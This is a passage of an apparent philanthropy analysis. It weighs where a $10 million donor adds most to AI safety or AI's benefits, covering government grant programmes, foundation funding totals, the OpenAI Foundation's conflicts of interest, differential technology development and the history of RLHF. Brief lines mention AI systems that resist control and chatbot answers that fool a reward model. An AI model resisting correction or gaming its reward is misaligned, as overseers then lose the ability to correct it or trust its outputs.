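AISI's Alignment Project is the closest any government has come to paying for the donor's loss-of-control research. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Canadian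 and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funds also contributed. Scientists also receive computing power and advice from AISI's staff.

The average grant is about £450,000, and none is larger than £1 million. In February the government promised a second round for the summer. The AI Security Institute later told applicants on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. October's budget increase may make further funding more likely, but a university can't hire a team for five years on that basis.

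AI Forge has fewer results so far. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call for interest from universities. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page for participants, listed 129 institutions and no active projects in August. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the programme has since invited proposals for a second cycle, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Only US universities can apply. DARPA's launch announcement gave no total budget.

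Companies have considerable influence over what AI Forge studies. DARPA drew up its list of 15 research challenges with leading AI developers and more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Companies will also join universities and officials in a forum that chooses and manages the projects. DARPA tells developers that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Their involvement is useful because academics badly need access to advanced models and computing power, but it also makes the programme a poor place to seek money for research that might justify stopping development.

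The donor's loss-of-control proposal costs $10 million, or about seven AI Forge awards. A team would have to win grant after grant to raise that much, adjusting its plans each time to what a government or its partners wanted. Displacement is therefore likely to be low for a large, multi-year project. It is higher for a one-year study of how to keep an AI agent within its permissions, because AI Forge, AISI and the developers all want to fund similar work.

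### When private and public money meet

A donation can also bring in public money. In 2022 and 2023 Open Philanthropy worked with the NSF on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for university research on making AI systems safe. The NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in October 2023. Dietterich had hoped in 2014 that the agency would become interested, and a private funder helped to make that happen. The NSF's reviewers also judged the proposals, a task he had thought would be difficult.

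How much such a partnership adds depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. Suppose a donor gives $10 million and an agency matches it. If the agency takes its $10 million entirely from other subjects, safety research gains $20 million, but those subjects lose $10 million. If the agency would have spent $6 million on AI safety anyway, the gain falls to $14 million. An agency might also offer no match and withdraw its own money, as the imaging company did when it heard of the donor's gift.

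The NSF's programme was new, so the last of these outcomes seems unlikely. But Congress sets the agency's budget, and a private gift doesn't automatically increase it, so the public share probably came at the expense of other research. That would still be worthwhile if safety research is more valuable than the research it displaced, but we can't credit the donor with the full public contribution.

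Outside partners helped the Alignment Project grow from £15 million to £27 million, but the British government might have found another £12 million itself if they had refused. The £120 million it later gave AISI makes this more plausible. But in early 2026, AISI's budget was due to stay flat for four years, so a donor would have had good reason to expect the gift to add to public spending rather than replace it.

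James Andreoni and Abigail Payne's *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) followed thousands of US charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. This was mostly because charities that won grants cut back on fundraising, not because donors lost interest. At that rate, a $1.5 million grant would leave a charity with only about $375,000 more in total.

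The loss to AI safety as a whole is probably smaller. A donor who isn't asked to support one group may give to another in the same field, and a university laboratory doesn't rely on fundraising letters the way many charities do. But the finding suggests that a research group may stop looking for private money once it has a public grant, even if the grant covers only one year of a four-year project. A donor who waits for applications could miss that group. A donor would do better to look through the projects that AISI and AI Forge have already chosen, find which will run out of money while the work is still going well, and offer to pay for the remaining years.

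## How foundations divide their money, and whether AI risk is still neglected

In 2015, a donor with $10 million could have nearly doubled the money going to AI risk. Elon Musk had just given that much, and two of the field's main institutes were each running on about $1 million a year. In August 2026, one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $352 million to AI safety, an average of more than $11 million a day, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

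AI risk as a whole is therefore far less neglected than when Karnofsky made it a priority. But some kinds of work may still be unfunded, and a donor has to find out which ones and whether more money would help them.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

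Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects, gets its figure of $409 million for 2025 by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. One of them supports work on catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money probably goes to risks other than AI. Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient applies that figure to AI and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million by September.

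The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. An asterisk marks an estimate, a target or a projection, and the totals are simple sums.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly with Tuna and Moskovitz's money | $409 million | $1 billion* |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million* |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million* |
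| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million* |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | Not listed | $100 million* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45 million* |
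| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15 million* | $40 million* |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million* |
| Four smaller funders | Manifund, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund and the Transformative AI Fund | $7 million | $33 million* |
| Total | | $566 million* | $1.85 billion* |

Some of these figures are unreliable. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and other causes. The same money can appear twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and BlueDot passes some of it on in small grants. Multi-year grants also inflate the total for the year in which a funder commits them. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress,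 covers three years, or about $23 million a year.

Even if every starred figure for 2026 except Coefficient's were double the true amount, total giving would still have risen about two and a half times in a year. A $10 million gift would add about 0.5% to the 2026 total, compared with more than 80% to the 2015 total.

### Why estimates of the field's size differ

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, puts funding for the whole field at $220 million in 2025, which is less than Coefficient alone gave by either count. The main reason is probably that he counts only what he calls "strict AI safety". That definition might exclude courses for newcomers, conferences and defences against hackers, which Coefficient includes in its security and field-building categories.

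Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much higher estimate. It reports that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024, which would put the AI figure at $450–750 million. Coefficient's own technical, security and field-building grants came to only $168 million in 2024, so the rest must have come from its policy work or other donors, unless the estimate is too high.

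These totals differ about threefold, too much for a donor to rely on any one of them. Trends within one funder's accounts are more reliable. Coefficient's giving doubled in 2025 and is set to nearly triple in 2026. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now only five to eight times the AI total in the table. But AI companies have grown too, and the four largest technology companies plan to spend nearly 400 times as much on capital investment in 2026 as these funders plan to give.

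### What foundations spend on AI's benefits

Spending on AI's benefits is harder to add up, because much of it comes from budgets for health, science and education. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan clinic trial and supported India's monsoon forecasts as part of its usual work on health and farming. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg now focus their philanthropy mainly on Biohub, a group of research institutes that uses AI to study cells and disease.

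Schmidt Sciences funds work on both AI risk and AI's benefits. Its safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. Manifund reports that the rest of its AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in AI capabilities.

Coefficient has also put some money into benefits. In 2026 it offered $10–30 million for research, policy, implementation and field-building on health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI, with particular attention to poorer countries. It told applicants that it was not looking for new AI tools or models for specific health outcomes, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This is consistent with the cases in Kenya and Nigeria, where the model was the cheapest part and donors could add more by paying for tests and delivery.

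Other foundations care most about who controls AI and who gains from it. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years. They want the public to have more say over AI in areas such as work, education and democracy. This $100 million a year is separate from funding for near-term uses, such as better X-ray tools, and from funding to prevent loss of control over AI.

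### The OpenAI Foundation

No donor could change these proportions more than the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, notes that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It now has more assets than the Gates Foundation or Harvard.

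In October 2025 the Foundation pledged $25 billion to two programmes. One funds life sciences and the search for cures. The other, AI resilience, aims to reduce the risks of AI. Two months later the Foundation still hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

The OpenAI Foundation gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes.

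The OpenAI Foundation has approved grants much faster than it has paid them. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements but paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy count that Manifund cites. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). So it has reached its $1 billion goal if approvals count, but probably not if only payments count. Such a lag is normal when a foundation grows quickly and pays for research in stages.

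A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion. But the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, and most of its wealth is in a company whose shares don't yet trade publicly. At $1 billion a year, it would need at least 25 years to fulfil its pledge. That pace might suit a programme to cure diseases, but it would be far too slow to prevent a catastrophe in 2027 or even 2040.

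Outsiders can't easily tell how the Foundation divides its money between benefits and risks. It announced its first $100 million of life-science grants in April 2026, and in October it gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is a guess based on that June amount. Resilience also covers defences against disease and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money goes to preventing loss of control.

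The OpenAI Foundation justifies the two programmes together, arguing that its grants should both help solve problems such as disease and prepare society for the challenges of advanced AI. Wojciech Zaremba, its co-founder and head of resilience, explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the first life-science grants are meant to help prevent and treat diseases like Alzheimer's.

An Alzheimer's drug that worked would have many buyers, so a grant to develop one could easily replace money that companies would have spent. The grant would be better spent on prevention trials that run longer than a patent lasts. Amodei claimed that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, but the Foundation has not made that claim.

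Critics worry mostly about the OpenAI Foundation's ties to the company. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that nonprofits and other foundations question the Foundation's independence and accountability. Zaremba still worked for OpenAI when the Foundation appointed him. Fortune (2026) discusses the Foundation's new grants alongside lawsuits that blame chatbots for mental health crises and public anger over data centres that may raise electricity bills.

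The OpenAI Foundation has a financial conflict of interest. If a grant led to a rule or research finding that cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.67 billion, more than it plans to give away in a year. This doesn't show that it has turned down any such project. Its community grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI or none, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But critics have reason to look closely at which safety research it funds.

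The Foundation also kept control of OpenAI when the company restructured, which gives it a power no other donor has. It could do more about catastrophic risk by making OpenAI slow down than by giving grants.

### Whether the field can use more money

In October 2025 Coefficient thought AI safety had plenty of room for more funding, meaning that the field could use much more money well at the time. It told outside donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety.

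A new funder could do much better than Good Ventures, the field's largest funder, partly because Good Ventures passes over some promising projects, including certain conservative policy groups. Many other groups want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so Good Ventures can't give them more until somebody else does.

Suppose a dollar given to one of these groups does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. An outside dollar allows Good Ventures to add a dollar of its own, which it takes from its marginal grant elsewhere:

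gain from one outside dollar = *v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

The outside dollar is worth twice as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar if *v* is 1.5, and five times as much if *v* is 3. Coefficient's range is therefore plausible even if these groups are only moderately better than the rest.

But Coefficient was trying to recruit donors and didn't publish the calculations behind its range. It was also comparing safety grants with one another, so even a fivefold advantage doesn't show whether safety is a better use of a donor's money than the X-ray clinics. And it made the claim before it nearly tripled its giving.

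By September 2026, Coefficient Giving said that its main constraint was now staff time and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, it names talent as the bottleneck. Manifund reports that the programme offers anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so Coefficient is not short of money.

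Large funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt had not named a successor by November. His move gave the OpenAI Foundation an experienced grantmaker without adding one to the field.

Small projects have a harder time getting funded. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that independent researchers and early-stage projects often fall below the large funders' thresholds, and that outsiders can't tell which ones need $30,000 to survive another quarter. According to Manifund, the site's first round received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the round's $1 million funded 33 projects at about $30,000 each. If all 33 had endorsements, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded, and funding them at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million.

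Similarly, a separate fund for research on corrigibility (how to build AI systems that accept correction) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The reviewers' endorsements are some evidence that good work went unfunded, though rejections alone don't prove it. The donor's $10 million would cover this funding gap several times over.

A donor funding a single $10 million project on loss of control faces more competition from other donors. Coefficient has given $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that studies alignment, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that resist control. Coefficient also approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. If the donor's team is very good, Coefficient might fund it within weeks.

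In that case the donor's money would displace Coefficient's. Less is lost this way than by displacing a company's money, because Coefficient would spend what it saved on its next-best grant rather than return it to shareholders. Still, the donor should ask whether Coefficient has seen the proposal and, if it said no, why. It would be encouraging if Coefficient refused because the team was too small or too political, but not if it refused because the research looked weak.

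### A wave of money from AI shares

The shortage of people could soon get worse. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation has barely begun to spend its money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years. Most of that money depends on very few advisers who can find and vet projects.

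Chuzeville modelled future funding for strict AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the shares of Anthropic's founders. He estimated how much of this wealth the owners could turn into cash, how much they would give away each year and how much of that would go to strict AI safety. In his base case, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035.

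He assumes that the field could responsibly spend only $920 million of the money in 2028. About $20 billion would pile up before 2033, when the field could first absorb a full year's money. He presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and invites people to challenge his assumptions, several of which deserve to be challenged.

His capacity figure looks low. Coefficient alone expects to commit more in 2026 than he thinks the whole field can use well in 2028. His definition is narrower, and some of the 2026 money may be wasted, but he probably underestimates how quickly organisations can grow when a funder encourages them. Grantees can also spend money on computing power, which requires fewer new staff, and Coefficient has urged them to budget more for it.

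In his projection, the field's capacity then grows by about 49% a year, from $920 million in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. If the field could already use the $1.85 billion in the table and its capacity grew at the same rate, it could absorb $6.84 billion by about 2030. That compares a broad count with a narrow one, so the true date may lie between 2030 and the date his projection implies.

The money may also arrive sooner than he assumes. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI expects to go public in 2027, after investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Chuzeville's figure of $221.5 billion for the Foundation's stake is 26% of OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. At the new valuation, 26% would be worth $325 billion, though sales of new shares have probably reduced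 the Foundation's share.

His weakest assumption is about what the owners will fund. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion a year to strict AI safety. That is about three times what it planned to invest in all its programmes in its first year, and 24 times the resilience grants it was finalising in June. If it gave strict safety only $130 million a year, the 2028 total would fall to about $3.8 billion, nearly all of it from Anthropic's founders. The founders have made a pledge, but they could spend the money on malaria or cancer instead.

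Given the same uncertainty, Coefficient argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. A donor who agrees could pay to train grantmakers and research managers now. If the expected funding never arrives, those people will still be useful, though they will have less money to give away.

### Why independent money matters

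In Chuzeville's base case, all the new money comes from owners whose wealth depends on OpenAI or Anthropic. Like the developers, these owners have little to gain from research that could justify stopping development. They may be sincere, but researchers who depend on their money can guess which findings would be unwelcome, and outsiders may not believe a reassuring result even if it is correct.

Some funders have rules to limit conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it explained that by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grants might affect. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that Coefficient plans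 to invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, although the shares could end up worth much less.

Relying on one donor causes problems even when that donor has no stake in AI companies. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total in the table and 54% of the 2026 total, so the field now depends on it somewhat less. But Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which look like separate funders, all rely partly on Moskovitz's money. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is among the backers of Lightcone Commons.

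A large funder's misjudgments affect most of the field. Coefficient admits that it was slow to recognise how much AI progress had raised the value of technical safety research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of that work. In 2026 the head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that confusion in the grant process had left some projects without support even though evaluators had recommended them. With more funders, a project rejected by one could apply to another.

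Policy groups have the most to gain from varied backers because their funding affects who will listen to them, whereas a research laboratory can do the same experiment with anyone's money. A conservative group is more persuasive to conservative lawmakers if its donors are recognisably conservative, and a group that works on European law benefits from European donors. A donor with no AI shares and the right political or national background could therefore achieve more with $1 million than Coefficient could.

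The same holds for independent audits and for research on whether development should stop. Developers and governments also have the least reason to fund these projects, so a large influx of money from AI shares may leave them as neglected as before.

### The case for present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, thinks donors and policymakers have focused on the wrong dangers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, diverts money and attention from harms that are already happening. They want more work on discrimination by algorithms, the treatment of workers who train AI, the effects of data centres on nearby communities and the concentration of power in a few companies.

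One objection from Müller and Spielkamp is that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any benefit to people alive today. The 1% is also only somebody's opinion, because nobody can measure the odds for superintelligence through repeated trials, as we can with a coin. Müller and Spielkamp add that this decision rule leaves no room for rights, because a large enough hypothetical benefit can always outweigh a violation.

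This is a good objection to arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people. It matters much less to a donor who fears a catastrophe within a few years, since that would kill or harm people alive now. That donor still has to guess how likely the catastrophe is, as does a donor who decides to ignore the risk.

They also argue that AI companies like talking about extinction because it doesn't threaten their business. But some safety funders support measures that could cost developers a great deal. Tallinn's priorities, for example, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The delays of 2026 were expensive too. Still, Müller and Spielkamp have a point that safety research can let a company look responsible while it avoids rules on how it treats users and workers.

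Müller and Spielkamp's claim about diverted resources needs evidence about what donors would otherwise have funded. Moskovitz and Tuna might have given more to global health or farm animals, which Coefficient also supports, and nothing to AlgorithmWatch's causes. Attention is different, because a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time to work on discrimination. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to an influential office, but not that Heinrich neglected other harms as a result.

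They also propose a path to catastrophe that many safety funders may overlook. Human rights violations can weaken a democracy, which may then be unable to cooperate against any serious threat, including dangerous AI. If they are right, some spending on present harms also reduces long-term risk. They concede that it would take empirical research to show that people are biased in choosing which risks to focus on.

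Neglectedness once favoured AI risk, but it may now favour work on AI's present harms. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about a twentieth of what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Other donors, regulators and courts also work on present harms, so the true gap is smaller, and nobody seems to have measured it. Still, a donor who chose AI risk in 2015 mainly because few people funded it would now, by the same reasoning, have to consider funding an investigation of how an algorithm treats welfare claimants.

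## Projects that serve both aims, and safety grants that speed up AI

Some projects reduce long-term AI risk and also bring near-term benefits. A laboratory that checks a city's sewage for new viruses helps hospitals during an ordinary winter, and it would also help if somebody used AI to design a germ. Other grants can work against their purpose. Research meant to make AI safe may also make it easier to sell, and the extra revenue pays for more powerful models.

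### Changing the order of arrival

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps which come first. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others, and called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, he favored advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and holding back biological weapons for as long as possible.

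Suppose that AI will let criminals attack hospital computers from January 2029, and that a good defence will be ready in September. Hospitals would be exposed for eight months. A donor who brings the defence forward by five months cuts the exposure to three months. A grant that brings both the attack and the defence forward by five months still leaves hospitals exposed for eight months, and allows five fewer months for slower precautions, such as passing a law.

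*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several ways to protect people. A safety technology alters the dangerous technology, as a method for controlling AI agents would. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology, like software with no flaws for an AI hacker to exploit. A substitute provides similar benefits at lower risk. A later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), cites low-emission energy as a case where people have deliberately managed when technologies arrive. The approach requires somebody to foresee what a technology will do and to hasten or delay its arrival, which the researchers think is sometimes possible.

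Foresight is hard even for Bostrom, who invented the idea. He thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help people survive other inventions, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. He also wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Even so, facing them later would leave more time for safety research.

Donors can mostly use only the half of Bostrom's idea that calls for speeding up protective technology. Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI, points out in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that one group can often accelerate a protective tool by itself, while delaying a harmful one may need wide agreement.

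The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to turn similar thinking into projects. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may deliver AI's benefits too slowly and leave some of its risks unsolved, so it rejects part of premise 1 and accepts premise 3. The collection began with 16 proposals. By January 2026, IFP reported that one of them had inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme for research laboratories, and that a philanthropic fund based on another would buy technical documents from drug companies. These are IFP's own claims about its influence. Both results concern faster science, and the security projects have attracted less money so far.

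### Spotting new diseases and making vaccines sooner

Most medical tests look for one known germ. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect germs nobody was looking for. Software then flags sequences that are unfamiliar or spreading fast. AI could do this better, but it needs many samples from ordinary weeks to learn what is normal. One of IFP's proposals is to collect that data, and Simon Grimm is now expanding such sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group.

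If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means catching it when it is about 38 times smaller (2 to the power of 21/4). Vaccines could also come faster if regulators approved a delivery system once and then let manufacturers swap in the payload for each new disease without a full review, as IFP suggests.

Companies sell flu vaccines and hospitals buy tests for sick patients, but a vaccine against a disease that nobody has caught has no customers yet. A city that pays for early warning also protects cities that paid nothing. Karnofsky said in an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that neither governments nor corporations have an incentive to worry about very unlikely worst cases.

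Governments have since proved him partly wrong, as Britain's £165 million for biosecurity shows. AI developers also pay a little, through the safety fund of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including a California Institute of Technology project that uses AI to detect biological threats. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme also covers defences against disease.

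That leaves donors with open data, early trials of vaccines for diseases that aren't yet spreading, and sewage sampling in countries that have no public programme. Donors should be more careful about funding a general AI model of biology, because it could also help someone design a weapon, while sewage sampling would be of little use to a terrorist.

### Repairing the software that everyone shares

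Programs written in C, an old and very common language, can accidentally write data beyond the memory reserved for it. An attacker who finds such a mistake can sometimes use it to run their own instructions. Rust is a newer language that checks memory use before a program runs and rejects most code that could fail this way.

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code. It proposes a nonprofit that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. The project would cost $100 million, and IFP expects it to save about $2 billion.

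That figure assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that every flaw costs $3,000 to fix. The average flaw then costs $24,000 in expected damage plus the repair, or $27,000. If Rust removes 70% of them, savings of $2 billion imply this many flaws in the original code:

$2 billion / (0.7 × $27,000) ≈ 106,000

This is about one flaw per 1,000 lines. With a tenth as many flaws, the project would still save $200 million, twice its cost. A bigger worry is that organisations might not install the new code, since IFP admits that they often run outdated software. IFP also admits that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees.

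An AI that finds software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can exploit a single flaw unless the defender repairs it and gets every user to update. Rewriting software in Rust favours defenders more clearly because it removes a class of flaws before anyone looks for them. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, though the proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a DARPA-backed project to translate C into Rust that researchers can formally verify.

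Large companies pay to protect their own code. Google, for instance, cut the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory mistakes from 76% to 24% in six years. But thousands of businesses depend on small libraries that a few volunteers maintain, and each business can wait for another to pay. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, is funding a three-year PhD on automatically translating code from C to Rust, and UK Research and Innovation will match the funding. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) says that language models write convincing Rust in small examples but struggle with whole codebases. Canonical will test the method on two of Ubuntu's security programs but hasn't promised to use the results.

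Charitable money for this work is still scarce. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that Craig Newmark's foundation gave $100,000 this year to a nonprofit that promotes memory-safe software. Herbie Bradley, who wrote the Great Refactor proposal, has grants from IFP and others to explore founding an organisation. He wanted the US government to provide $50–75 million and industry to provide 30–40% of the total. If both did, they would cover at least $80 million, and a donor's $10 million might replace some of that. The gift would add more now, before either has committed, by paying for translating the first few libraries and for expert reviewers, since Bradley expects checking the code to take longer than translating it.

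### Tools for forecasting and public reasoning

Forethought wants AI to help people foresee dangers and agree on how to respond. Its examples include forecasting systems, fact-checkers, negotiation assistants and software that verifies treaties. A good forecasting system could also help donors. A donor deciding whether to fund a fellowship that ends in 2029 would benefit greatly from knowing whether AGI is closer to 2027 or 2050.

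Investors already pay for forecasts but have reason to keep them private, because traders earn very little from a prediction everyone has seen. Forethought accepts that companies will build the most valuable tools soon after they become possible, and that a donor couldn't speed up a key tool by decades. A donor might speed up an obviously profitable product by only weeks, but one that is harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years. Forethought argues that even a small gain could matter if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

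Donors could pay for public tests of how accurate AI forecasts are, collections of past mistakes to train advisers on, or help for a ministry preparing to use the tools. Like the weather models that became free, software that gets better forecasts out of today's models may be useful only until the next model comes out. Forethought thinks a temporary improvement is still worth buying at a critical time.

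This is the least proven of the three examples. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, but it supports this with reasoning, not with trials of whether better forecasts lead officials to make better decisions. Officials could ignore even accurate warnings. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power.

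### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the grant began a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

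Good Ventures' grant to OpenAI was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. The foundation acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Restricting the grant to safety might not have helped much, since OpenAI could have moved its own safety budget to something else.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, and that the real benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement as a safety venture. If so, the grant could have sped up AI by making OpenAI more attractive to people who worried about the risks.

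In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant replied that OpenAI would have existed without it and hadn't needed to sell a board seat. The defender said Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes. Another participant objected that the criticism doesn't depend on the grant having created OpenAI, because without it OpenAI might have had less money or accepted worse terms from investors.

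Karnofsky later said that the board seat, which was meant to last a few years, let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. He was right that influence was cheap in 2017, since $30 million would now cover about three hours of OpenAI's operating costs. But he left the board before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI later broke its promise to the superalignment team. Nobody has publicly identified a major decision that his presence changed. The grant probably did little to speed up AI, but there is also little evidence that it made AI safer, which is a poor result for more than half of a safety budget.

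### How human feedback made chatbots easier to sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a stronger example of safety research that sped up AI. It addresses a problem that worried Karnofsky in 2016, badly specified goals. For example, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip without anyone having defined one.

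Developers later applied the method to chatbots in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict text from the internet. If a user asks how to fix a leaking tap, it may reply with more questions about taps, as a web page might.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to each request, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices.
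4. The chatbot practises on new requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the model in step 2 discourages strange answers that fool the reward model.

The scores in step 3 have a precise meaning:

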